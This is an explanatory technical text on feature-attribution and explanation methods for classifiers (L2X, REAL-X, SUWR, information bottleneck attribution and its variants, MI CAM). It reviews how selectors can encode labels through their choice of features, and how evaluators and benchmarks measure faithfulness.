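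The image test used the 3s and 8s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small convolutional network told them apart with 99.7% accuracy. Each image consisted of 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and L2X chose 4 of them. Chen and colleagues set the other 45 patches to zero and ran the original network on the result. It made the same prediction as on the full image 95.8% of the time.

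Evaluating the patches with the original network was sensible, because its training had ended before the selector's began and the two could not have adapted to each other. But masked pixels are set to zero, which is also the colour of the MNIST background, so covering a patch erases any ink in it. An 8 without its left-hand strokes looks much like a 3, so the choice of patches can push the prediction one way or the other. The 95.8% is also hard to put in context beyond the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two digits, since Chen and colleagues gave no figure for random patches or for another attribution method.

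### Ten digits from one pixel

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) ran L2X on all ten digits, letting it choose individual pixels. When L2X chose one pixel per image (k = 1), its predictor identified 96.0% of the test digits, compared with 97.8% for a model given all 784 pixels.

The pixel's own value can't explain this. If a pixel is either black or white, a predictor given only its value can predict at most two of the ten digits, which limits its accuracy to about 20%.

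Jethani and colleagues built an evaluator called EVAL-X to test how well the values of the pixels L2X chose predict the label. EVAL-X is a separate network trained to predict the label from inputs in which each feature is masked independently with probability one half. Because the masking doesn't depend on the image, the network learns nothing from which features are missing and has to rely on the values of the rest. Its accuracy on the pixels L2X chose was 11.4%, close to chance.

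The 11.4% is a rough figure. A coin flip decided whether each of the 784 pixels was visible in the evaluator's training inputs, so these nearly always had between 350 and 434 visible pixels, and an input with one visible pixel was far outside that range. The conclusion doesn't depend on the 11.4%, because the gap between 96.0% and the 20% ceiling is large enough to support it. The evaluator seems accurate for small tables. On three tables with 11 features each, Jethani and colleagues compared it with 2,048 separate models, one for every possible subset of features, and the AUROCs never differed by more than 0.027.

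### How a choice of features carries the answer

Imagine digit images with a row of ten extra pixels along the top edge that are white in every image. They say nothing about the digit. A selector and predictor with k = 1 can still use them to get every answer right:

1. The selector receives the whole image and recognises, say, a 7.
2. It selects the eighth white pixel. (A 0 would have been the first, a 1 the second, and so on.)
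3. The predictor receives an image that is black except for one white dot in the eighth position.
4. In training, a dot in that position has always come with a 7, so the predictor answers 7.

This code can emerge without anyone designing it, because both networks train on the same loss. Once the predictor learns an accidental link between a digit and a position, the loss falls, and training pushes the selector to strengthen the link. The example uses white pixels because L2X masks with zeros, so the predictor couldn't distinguish a selected black pixel from a masked one.

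If the ten digits are equally common, the estimated information here is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the most there could be. The values of the chosen pixels contribute none of it. The lower bound is still valid, but it is a bound on something else. The predictor's input reveals which features the selector chose as well as their values, and the selector based that choice on the whole of x. The information available to the predictor is therefore

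I(S, X_S; Y) = I(S; Y) + I(X_S; Y | S)

The first term is the information that the choice of features gives about the class, and the second is what the feature values add once the choice is known. In the example, they are 3.32 and 0 bits. So a high estimate of mutual information may come entirely from the selector, which cannot be detected from the estimate alone.

Jethani and colleagues proved that successful training leads to this under certain conditions. They considered selectors that are penalized for each feature they choose, such as INVASE, a method by Yoon and colleagues that decides separately whether to keep or mask each feature. If the label is a deterministic function of the input and there are no more classes than features, the selector in the best selector-predictor pair never chooses more than one feature. Choosing at most one pixel out of 784 can transmit 785 different messages,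 and only ten are needed to identify a digit. Choosing two pixels allows more than 300,000 messages, enough to transmit the selector's degree of confidence as well.

### Why branching features disappear

Encoding can also be partial, where the selection includes relevant features but omits an important one. Jethani and colleagues made three tables much like the switch table. In the first, the label depends on x₁ and x₂ when x₁₁ is negative, and on x₃ to x₆ otherwise. They call x₁₁ a control flow feature because it affects the label only by determining which of these two rules applies.

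The selector receives x₁₁ and can select {x₁, x₂} or {x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆} depending on its value. The selected columns already indicate which rule the predictor should use, so adding x₁₁ to the selection would not improve the prediction, and under INVASE it would add another penalty. The best selector therefore leaves x₁₁ out, even though it matters for every row.

Such an omission could matter in medicine, for example when assessing patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, means that heart imaging will be most informative about their risk of death. A normal level may point to a cause outside the heart, for which a chest X-ray is more useful. An explanation that includes one of the scans but not troponin omits the reason for choosing that scan.

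L2X has no penalty, only the limit k, so it can include the branching feature, x₁₁, when there is room to spare. The results fit this. On the third table, both branches use four features and L2X's tuned k was 5, so one place was always free, and L2X chose x₁₁ in 61.5% of cases. On the other two tables, k was 4 and one branch needed all four places, and L2X chose x₁₁ in 24.3% and 31.2% of cases.

### Training the predictor on random masks

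The repair that Jethani and colleagues proposed, REAL-X, changes how the predictor learns. Its predictor trains on random masks, in the same way as EVAL-X:

maximise E[log q(y | x masked by coin flips)]

The selector then trains against that predictor, with a penalty λ per feature:

maximise E[log q(y | x masked by the selector) − λ × number of features chosen]

The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code from them. In the white-pixel example, it would assign each digit a probability of about 10% if given only a dot in the eighth position. Selecting that dot would add a penalty of λ without improving the prediction.

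They also tested BASE-X to check that any improvement came from this change. BASE-X uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains its predictor jointly with the selector. On MNIST, they tuned each method to use as few pixels as possible while keeping its own predictor's accuracy within 5% of the full model's.

| MNIST, ten digits | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy under the evaluator |
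|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is the most useful here because joint training is the only intended difference between them. BASE-X often signalled a 1 or a 7 by choosing a few pixels or none.

The table is unfairly favourable to REAL-X for two reasons. First, the tuning rule favours encoding, because a method that can encode will keep its accuracy even when it selects a single pixel. The rule picked k = 1 for L2X, so the table does not show how L2X's selections would perform at k = 50. Second, REAL-X's selector was trained against a network with the same objective as the evaluator, so some of its advantage may come from suiting that kind of network.

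The synthetic tables don't have this weakness, because the relevant features are known. Each cell gives the results for the three tables in order.

| Method | Branching feature chosen (%) | Relevant features chosen (%) | Chosen features that were irrelevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100, 100, 100 | 98.4, 96.7, 93.5 | 10.7, 6.3, 2.6 |
| L2X | 24.3, 31.2, 61.5 | 78.5, 81.1, 81.0 | 22.0, 20.2, 19.0 |
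| INVASE | 41.1, 47.2, 37.6 | 80.6, 80.4, 86.3 | 1.3, 3.1, 1.1 |
| BASE-X | 35.0, 24.5, 27.2 | 84.7, 75.6, 83.5 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.1 |

REAL-X found the branching feature every time. However, it made more false discoveries than INVASE and BASE-X on all three tables, though fewer than L2X. Jethani and colleagues attribute the extra false discoveries to the random masks, which require the predictor to handle arbitrary selections.

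The methods barely differed in predictive accuracy. On the first table, the accuracy under the evaluator was 68.6% for REAL-X, 68.5% for BASE-X and 68.4% for L2X, although BASE-X and L2X missed the branching feature most of the time. With real data, these scores are usually all that is available, and the three methods would have seemed equally good.

The last test used chest X-rays that were either normal or showed cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Every method's own predictor was at least 73% accurate. Under the evaluator, accuracy fell to between 51% and 54% for L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, which is close to chance, while REAL-X did better. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections, shown in random order, on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose the condition. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

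Expert approval is usually better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. Here it is stronger evidence of faithfulness than usual, because radiologists don't know the code that a selector can develop with the predictor trained alongside it. A selection that informs only that predictor should look useless to them, as most of L2X's did.

### Encoding without a shared code

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) formally defined encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* and found that REAL-X can still encode, even though it stops the predictor from learning a code.

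Their main example has three fair bits, a, b and c. When c = 1 the label copies a, and when c = 0 it copies b, with a 10% chance of error in both cases. Suppose a selector may show only one bit and picks whichever one the label copies. The gains below follow from their example, in bits above knowing nothing:

| Selection | Predictor trained with the selector | Evaluator trained on random masks |
|---|---|---|
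| Always a | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Always c | 0 | 0 |
| a if c = 1, otherwise b | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| All three bits | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The jointly trained predictor gets the full 0.53 bits from one visible bit, because the choice between a and b reveals c. The evaluator's predictions don't account for this. Across all inputs, a equals the label 70% of the time, so when the evaluator receives a = 1, it predicts a label of 1 with 70% confidence. But the selector shows a only when the label copies it, and then the prediction is right 90% of the time. Although the evaluator is underconfident, it still scores three times as well as when it always receives a. The improvement comes from c, which the explanation doesn't include.

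L2X also has this problem in theory. When k = 1, the selector in the third row is optimal by the criterion that Chen and colleagues proved, so even a perfect estimate of p(Y | x_S) would not have prevented the omission.

The definition covers both this case and the white pixels. A selector encodes if, for some features and values that it actually shows, learning that it chose those features changes the probability of the label even when their values are already known. Here the label is 1 with probability 0.7 given a = 1, and with probability 0.9 given a = 1 and the fact that the selector chose a, so the selector encodes. A selector that always shows the same features cannot encode, because its choice adds no information about the label.

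Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode. But reaching that score can take more features than a short explanation allows, and below it an encoding selector may outscore one that doesn't encode, as the table shows. They also proved that an encoding selector can get the top score on ROAR, a test that retrains a network on masked inputs.

Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the information about the label gained from learning that a set was selected, once the values in the set are known. In the three-bit example, that information is 0.147 bits. With α = 20, which they used throughout, the selector's score falls from −0.64 to −3.57 bits. A selector that avoids encoding can't score below −1 bit here, the negative of the label's entropy, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

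They then tested REAL-X on images made of four patches. Two patches on the left had a colour, and two on the right showed a cat or a dog. The colour determined which of the two animals set the label. Limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the animal that the colour pointed to on every image, so its selections never showed that colour played a part. In a simulated table with the same structure, it made the equivalent selection on at least 80% of inputs. This is consistent with the 100% rate of 2021, because REAL-X could then select several features at a small penalty each, including the branching feature. With a strict limit of one, it leaves out the branching feature because that feature doesn't help predict the label by itself.

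STRIPE-X flagged these REAL-X selections, but it relies on another trained network to estimate its penalty. With a large α, errors in that estimate can give a low score to a selector that doesn't encode, while a small α lets some encoding go undetected.

A selector can also be designed to game the evaluator. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, chose words from film reviews using two simple rules that needed only the classifier's predicted labels. With only ten tokens (words or parts of words) selected, accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7%, within ten percentage points of the accuracy on full reviews. Words such as "terrible" predict a bad review on average, so a selector can use one to signal a label that was predicted from other evidence, and an evaluator that relies on the word's usual meaning will predict the same label.

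### Selecting without access to the unselected features

All of these selectors have access to the complete input when they choose features. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, proved that this access must be restricted to keep the selection from leaking information about the label or the unselected features. They require that the probability of a selection depend only on the values of the selected features, so there is leakage if changing an unselected value can change the selection.

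They illustrate a leak with two independent bits whose sum is the label. A selector shows x₁ when both bits are 1, x₂ when exactly one is 1, and nothing when both are 0. Each sum has its own selection, so a predictor that knows the scheme is always right, with an average of 0.75 features shown. Changing a hidden value exposes the leak. At (1, 1) the selector shows x₁, but if the hidden x₂ changes to 0, it shows x₂ instead, so the selection depended on a value it was supposed to leave out.

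Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), satisfies the condition by construction. It begins with every feature masked. At each step, a network receives only the values revealed so far and either stops or selects what to reveal next. Revealed features are never masked again, so any feature still masked at the end has had no influence at any step.

In their first experiment, Oosterhuis and colleagues used a table of ten bits in which all 1,024 combinations were equally likely. The table was small enough for them to compute the lowest prediction error that any selector without leakage could reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet, a network for tables that combines selection and prediction, all had errors below this limit, which is possible only with leakage. SUWR's error did not fall below it. This test is stricter than the evaluator's because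 it compares each method with a proven limit instead of another trained network.

Leakage was no longer an advantage on separate test data. On one table, which follows the same rule as the first table of the 2021 retest, SUWR had an AUROC of 0.810, compared with 0.792 for INVASE, 0.781 for L2X and 0.748 for REAL-X. A predictor given exactly the right features reached 0.818. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage creates extra ways to overfit. SUWR chose the branching feature every time, but 20% of its selected features were irrelevant, about twice INVASE's rate. REAL-X also chose the branching feature every time, but 41.9% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with the 10.7% that Jethani and colleagues had reported on the same kind of table. This difference suggests that the rates depend a good deal on tuning.

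On images, REAL-X did worse than a method that picks the same pixels for every image. SUWR did better than both on the MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothes, shoes and bags. It correctly classified one pair of trousers from two patches of nine pixels. For a bag it used four patches, one of them empty, which shows that a blank area can be informative.

The guarantee against leakage limits how much the choice of features can vary between inputs. SUWR chooses its first feature with the same probabilities for every input, because no values are visible yet. With a budget of one feature, any method without leakage must do the same. Suppose there are two features whose values can occur in all combinations. The probability of choosing x₁ may depend only on x₁, and the probability of choosing x₂ only on x₂. The two probabilities must add up to 1 for every combination, so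 both must be constant. A one-feature explanation that changes from input to input must therefore reveal something about the feature it leaves out. Much of the appeal of methods like L2X was that they would find a different short list for each input, but very short lists can vary little without leakage.

SUWR also guarantees only that its selections are faithful to its own predictions, not to those of an existing classifier. To explain another model, one would have to train SUWR to imitate that model's outputs, and the imitation could rely on different features.

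## Adding noise inside an image classifier: information bottleneck attribution

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) explains an existing image classifier without training a second one to imitate it. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) kept the classifier's weights fixed and added noise to its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. IBA looks for the most noise it can add while the network still predicts the right class. The heatmap shows where in the image the signal had to be preserved for that prediction.

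### Mixing activations with noise

Schulz and colleagues worked with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In ResNet-50 they added the noise after the third of five stages. By then the photograph has become a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 512 activations at each, about 400,000 in all. IBA replaces each activation R with a mixture:

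Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise ε has a normal distribution with the activation's mean and standard deviation across the dataset. Each activation has its own λ. The activation passes unchanged when λ = 1, and noise replaces it entirely when λ = 0.

Noise matched to the usual size of the activations should be closer to what the later layers normally receive than the effects of a black square pasted onto the photograph. The resemblance is only partial, though. An equal mixture of independent signal and noise has half the variance of either. IBA also draws the noise separately for each activation, so the noise lacks the correlations between neighbours that a real image produces.

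### The cost of letting a signal through

IBA chooses the values of λ by minimising

L = L_CE + β × L_I

L_CE is the network's cross-entropy loss on the target class, which rises when the noise harms the prediction. L_I estimates how much information about R remains in Z, and β sets the weight of L_I.

The exact amount, I(R;Z), depends on how Z is distributed over all images, which is too hard to compute. Schulz and colleagues replaced that distribution with a simple stand-in, Q, which treats every activation as normal and independent of the others. The cost then has an exact relation to the information:

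L_I = E[KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q(Z))] = I(R;Z) + KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)) ≥ I(R;Z)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, so L_I is at least as large as the information. IBA therefore minimises an upper bound on the information, unlike L2X, which maximises a lower one.

For an activation z standard deviations from its mean, the cost in bits is

log₂(1/(1 − λ)) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²z² − 1] / (2 ln 2)

Take an activation two standard deviations above its mean, with λ = 0.5. The mixture is centred one standard deviation above the mean and has half the usual spread. The first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.18, so the cost is about 1.18 bits. Other values of λ give:

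| λ | Activation at its mean | Activation two standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 4.94 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

An average activation still costs something to transmit, because learning that it is average is also information.

L_I is an upper bound on the mutual information only when averaged over images. If an activation is normally distributed and λ is always 0.5, L_I averages 0.64 bits, somewhat above the true mutual information of 0.5 bits. But an activation two standard deviations from the mean contributes 1.58 bits to the mutual information, more than its L_I value of 1.18 bits. The number at one place in one heatmap is therefore an estimate that can be too high or too low.

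To make the heatmap, IBA adds up the information in bits across all channels at each grid position, then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. In one of Schulz and colleagues' examples, the faces of some monkeys get up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree gets almost none.

These bits measure how much detail about the activations gets through, not how much information about the class does. At the recommended β, they add up to tens of thousands in ResNet-50, whereas naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits. The total also includes the same detail repeatedly when channels respond to the same thing, because Q treats them as independent.

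### Fitting the noise

In the main version, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, IBA fits λ to each image separately. Every λ starts at about 0.993, so almost all of the signal passes through. Ten steps of gradient descent then lower λ where the signal matters little to the prediction. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise, so a heatmap takes 100 runs of the network. IBA also blurs λ slightly across neighbouring positions, because some layers skip positions and would otherwise leave a grid pattern in the map.

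The Readout Bottleneck instead trains a second network on the whole training set to predict λ from the classifier's activations at several depths, so λ doesn't have to be fitted for each new image. Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the per-image version, which scored higher in their tests.

### What a score of zero guarantees

An activation scores zero only when λ = 0, meaning that noise has completely replaced it. If the network still gives the right class, it didn't need that activation. Schulz and colleagues offer this guarantee for all the zero-scored regions together, since noise replaces them all at once. They add that the network may still use information from these regions when there is no noise.

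Occlusion and IBA treat redundant features differently. For the earlier function that returns 1 when at least one of two features is present, occlusion gives both features zero. IBA can save bits by replacing one feature with noise and keeping the other, and which one it keeps may depend on the random noise. A score of zero for the replaced feature correctly shows that the output doesn't need it, but the function uses both features. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that in a photograph with several objects of the same class, the per-image version may discard some of the evidence.

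Evidence against the target class can also receive zero attribution. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of test images correctly without added noise, and 98.4% with per-image noise at β = 10/k, where k is the number of activations. The fitting procedure receives the correct label, and the fitted noise evidently suppressed activations that had contributed heavily to the original, wrong predictions. The Readout Bottleneck doesn't receive the label, and its accuracy at the same β was 66.0%.

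The guarantee also depends on β. At β = 100/k, the per-image version's accuracy fell to 42.7%, so many of its heatmaps came from a network that no longer classified the image correctly. Before relying on a score of zero, a user should check that the network still predicts the same class with the noise added.

The scores also apply to activations rather than pixels. Each activation in the middle of a convolutional network responds to a patch of the photograph, and neighbouring patches overlap, so a pixel under a zero-scored position may still affect the output through the positions next to it.

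IBA has one clear advantage over the information scores in the three-feature example. It avoids crediting unused copies because it intervenes on the model instead of measuring how the model's inputs and outputs vary together. In that example, X₃ carried a full bit about the output although the model didn't use it. If one added noise to the model's inputs, noise in X₃ would leave the output unchanged, so passing X₃ would increase the information penalty without improving the prediction, and its best λ would be zero. The suppressor X₂ would keep a positive score as long as β was small enough, since noise in X₂ would make the subtraction inaccurate. In practice, the blur and the small number of steps can leave some credit on activations that the network doesn't use.

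### The ImageNet comparison of 2020

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines on both networks. One test used the bounding boxes people have drawn around objects in ImageNet. For a box containing n pixels, it measured the share of the n highest-scored pixels that lay inside the box. They used 11,849 images whose box covered less than a third of the picture.

The other main test, image degradation, divides the image into square tiles and replaces them with a constant colour, starting once from the highest-scored tiles and once from the lowest-scored. With a good map, the class probability should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The test score is the area between the two probability curves.

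| Method | Boxes, ResNet-50 | Boxes, VGG-16 | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA per image, β = 10/k | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| IBA per image, β = 1/k | 0.606 | 0.566 | 0.573 | 0.583 |
| IBA, trained readout | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.541 | 0.517 |
| IG | 0.372 | 0.396 | 0.424 | 0.453 |
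| Saliency | 0.363 | 0.393 | 0.305 | 0.362 |
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The degradation columns use tiles of 14 by 14 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

IBA beat the best baseline on each network by a large margin, 0.152, in the bounding-box test. In the degradation test, it nearly tied with Guided Grad-CAM, which did slightly better on ResNet-50 with 14-pixel tiles and slightly worse with 8-pixel tiles (0.565 against IBA's 0.573).

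The degradation result is weaker than it looks because Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings for the best degradation score but ran the other methods with the settings their inventors had suggested. The tuning could easily account for a margin of 0.009 on VGG-16.

The search did not target the boxes, so it is less likely to explain that lead. But a box marks where the object is, and a classifier may rely on something else. Schulz and colleagues mention a photograph of a locomotive in which a map might correctly highlight the tracks. The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. When they summed the attribution inside the box instead of counting top pixels, plain gradient maps came first on ResNet-50 because a few extreme values dominated the sum. They rejected that version as not robust.

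A third test, Sensitivity-n, hides random sets of n pixels and checks whether the total attribution of the hidden pixels correlates with the drop in the class score. With 8-pixel tiles, IBA did best on both networks when more than 2,000 pixels were hidden. Occlusion with tiles of the same size scored perfectly for small n because its attributions are defined as the drops that the test measures.

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied the method to language models and reported better results than IG and LIME on four datasets.

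### InputIBA: moving the bottleneck to the pixels

IBA's user has to choose which layer to add noise to. A late layer has a coarse grid, so the map is blurry. In an early layer, the activations fit the normal distribution Q less well, so IBA overestimates the information passing through. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, show the problem with early layers on a photograph of a broom. As they move the noise towards the first layer of VGG-16, the information spreads evenly over the picture and the broom fades from the map.

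Their method, InputIBA, gets a map at full resolution in three steps:

1. Run ordinary IBA at a deep layer to find which activations the prediction needs.
2. Find a noise mask for the pixels, λ_G, that makes the image produce roughly those noisy activations at the deep layer. InputIBA trains a small generator for this, against a second network that tries to distinguish its output from the target.
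3. Fit a final pixel mask, Λ, with a loss like IBA's, but use the result of step 2 to decide what counts as costly.

The third step changes what the bits measure. A pixel two standard deviations above its mean, with Λ = 0.5, still counts as 1.18 bits if step 2 blocked it completely (λ_G = 0), but as 0 bits if step 2 let it through (λ_G = 1). The loss therefore penalizes departures from what the deep layer selected and doesn't measure the amount of information in the pixel. InputIBA reports the mask Λ itself as the attribution.

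Zhang and colleagues introduced a stricter box score that also penalises attribution outside the box. On 1,000 ImageNet images, InputIBA scored 0.476, IBA 0.356, Grad-CAM 0.283 and IG 0.155. Guided backpropagation came joint second with 0.421, even though Schulz and colleagues had found that its maps change little when random numbers replace a large part of the network's weights. So a method can evidently score well on box tests without explaining what the network learned.

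The removal tests are better evidence. When Zhang and colleagues deleted or inserted pixels in order of importance, InputIBA did best and IG did poorly. When they instead retrained a network on the masked images, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations (a method that fits a smooth mask to the image) did slightly better than InputIBA. Smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap, so scores on that test depend partly on smoothness.

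Applying the bottleneck to the input also helps when positions in a network's inner layers don't correspond to positions in the input. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a film review classified by a recurrent network, IBA gave every word a high score, while InputIBA picked out relevant words. InputIBA is slower, taking 24 seconds per image on a single graphics card. Zhang and colleagues also warn that, even for their own method, good results on current tests don't prove that an attribution is right.

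### Sharing one mask across the layers of a transformer

Vision transformers cut the image into patches and represent each one by a list of numbers called a token, which every layer updates. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the regions IBA highlights depend on which layer receives the noise. On a photograph of a cannon, IBA highlighted the barrel when the noise was in the second layer and parts of the wheels when it was in later layers. No layer was consistently the best choice across images.

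Their method, CoIBA, adds noise in several layers at once, from the fourth to the twelfth in the standard-sized model. Each patch has a single λ that applies to all of its channels in all of those layers. A patch with λ = 0 is therefore replaced by noise in every one of them, which tests more strictly whether the prediction needs it. However, transformers mix tokens in every layer, so a token in the fourth layer already contains information from other patches. A λ of zero therefore describes the token rather than the original patch, which may have passed information to other tokens before the noise began.

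CoIBA penalizes only the information that passes through the first noisy layer, I(R₁;Z₁). Hong and colleagues argue that this amount is at least the average over all the noisy layers, so limiting it limits the rest and a single β is enough. I(R₁;Z₁) does limit how much information later layers can carry about the original activations R₁, but it doesn't necessarily limit how much each layer retains from the one before, since that includes noise added along the way. The guarantee for patches with λ = 0 doesn't need the inequality, because it rests on the model still making the same prediction after the noise is added.

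Hong and colleagues tested CoIBA on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images in which the tester can remove individual parts, such as the beak, and observe the effect. On a combined score for explanation quality, CoIBA got 0.90, two methods designed for transformers got 0.88, and the original IBA got 0.81.

The ImageNet test removed between 20% and 80% of the pixels and filled the gaps with estimated values. For the standard-sized transformer, removing the most relevant pixels first left an average score of 16.6 with CoIBA's ranking and 21.0 with IBA's, where lower is better. Removing the least relevant first left 73.7 with CoIBA and 68.8 with IBA, where higher is better. CoIBA beat every competing method on all five transformers. IBA was limited to one fixed layer, the sixth, although the best layer varied from image to image.

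### Explaining matches between images and text

OpenAI's CLIP turns images and captions into vectors and scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them. It has no fixed list of classes, so a bottleneck needs a target other than a class label. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduced M2IB, which uses the caption as the target when explaining the image, and the image as the target when explaining the caption.

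Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that the random noise makes results vary between runs and that β can change an explanation entirely. They also point out that a score in bits is never negative, so it can't mark features that count against a match. Their method, NIB, multiplies all activations z in a layer by the same number λ, and lets the noise shrink to nothing. The score of position i is then

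A(zᵢ) = Σ_c ∫₀¹ [∂s(λz)/∂(λz_ic)] × z_ic dλ

where s is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over the channels c. This is the formula for IG, applied to a hidden layer with zero activations as the baseline. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the change in similarity between the baseline and the full activations.

NIB's name still refers to information, but the method has little to do with it. Without noise, shrinking z to λz loses no information unless λ = 0, because dividing by λ recovers z exactly. Zhu and colleagues prove that their upper bound on the information rises with λ, but the bound goes to infinity as the noise vanishes. It seems better to judge NIB as a version of IG with a particular baseline.

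NIB did well when Zhu and colleagues masked the low-scored parts of ImageNet images and measured how far the match with the text fell. The fall was 0.90 for NIB, 1.16 for M2IB, 2.55 for Grad-CAM, 4.73 for saliency and 4.79 for FastIG, a faster form of IG. When they masked text instead, the fall was 0.42 for NIB and 2.60 for M2IB. NIB used the ninth layer in both tests. The third layer would have given a better result on images (0.69) but a far worse one on text (2.37), so the choice of layer matters as much as it did for IBA.

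*TIB* (Huang, Liu and Jiao, 2026) addresses captions that don't fit their image, which are common in data collected from the web. A standard bottleneck is optimized to preserve the match between image and caption whether or not there is one, so it highlights part of the image even when the caption describes a different scene. TIB adds a small network that predicts a noise level for each image-text pair. A high level indicates an unreliable pair and reduces the emphasis on preserving the match, which makes the map fainter.

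They tested TIB on RefCOCO, a collection of photographs in which each caption describes a marked region. The score is the overlap between the highlighted area and that region, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over five runs. They used both matching captions and captions they had altered in two ways.

| Method | Matching captions | Captions with selective bias | Captions with perturbation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
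| TIB | 16.26 | 14.21 | 11.83 |
| M2IB | 14.20 | 11.76 | 8.73 |
| NIB | 11.96 | 9.72 | 7.08 |
| Grad-CAM | 8.89 | 7.42 | 5.36 |

TIB's lead over M2IB on matching captions is about the size of the variation between M2IB's runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.18. M2IB was better than NIB at finding the described region. But on the same photographs, masking the low-scored parts of the image lowered the match by 0.84 with M2IB's maps, compared with 0.72 for NIB and a similar 0.74 for TIB. A smaller drop is better, so the two tests rank M2IB and NIB in opposite orders. The masking test is closer to measuring what CLIP responds to.

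### MI CAM and other uses of the word "information"

Some methods with similar names measure something else. For example, *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025) changes how a classifier is trained so that ordinary attribution methods give clearer maps, and it uses a measure of dependence other than mutual information.

*MI CAM* (Iyer, Iyer and P, 2025) weights a network's feature maps by their mutual information with the input image. Like Grad-CAM, it adds up the weighted maps, but it doesn't take the weights from gradients. To calculate each weight, it enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, converts the image to greyscale, and pairs the activation and brightness at each pixel position as one observation. The mutual information measures how well the activation at a position predicts the brightness there.

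This calculation doesn't use the network's output. In a photograph of a white dog on dark grass, a feature map that responds only to the dog gets a high weight, but so does one that responds only to the grass, since both separate bright pixels from dark ones. If the photograph also contained a cat, the resulting map would be the same whether one asked about "dog" or "cat". Replacing the final layers, which turn the feature maps into class scores, wouldn't change it either. Iyer and colleagues describe the method as class-agnostic and count this as an advantage, because it avoids bias towards a class. But it also means that the weights can't distinguish features the classifier relies on for a prediction from features it ignores.

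*Informative Class Activation Maps* (2021) comes closer to measuring what an explanation should measure. It starts from the pointwise mutual information between an image and a label, which for a classifier with M equally common classes is log(Mp), where p is the label's predicted probability. Its method, infoCAM, scores a region by how much more it adds to the chosen class's score than to another class's. These region scores use the classifier's output weights, so they change with the chosen class.

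MI CAM nevertheless did well in standard tests on VGG-16. When Iyer and colleagues kept only the pixels above a threshold in each map, the probability of the class fell by an average of 79.0% with MI CAM and 90.4% with Grad-CAM. Maps with large bright areas have an advantage in this test because they leave more of the photograph in place. In another test, the highest-scored pixel fell inside the object's box in 70% of images for MI CAM and 60% for Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM, which finds the main pattern in the feature maps and also ignores the class, did best, at 76%. Most ImageNet photographs have one prominent object, so a method can do well on this test by finding that object, whatever the classifier does with it.

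## Randomising the network's weights

A heatmap can highlight the most prominent object in a photograph without depending on the classifier. Some attribution maps look much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that only marks sharp changes in brightness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test of whether a map depends on the classifier, in which the network's weights are replaced with random numbers and the map is computed again.

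### The two tests

The main test resets the network from the top down:

1. Compute the heatmap of an image with the trained network.
2. Reset the layer nearest the output to random weights and compute the heatmap again.
3. Reset the next layer down as well, and carry on until the whole network is random.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

In a variant, the tester resets one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained.

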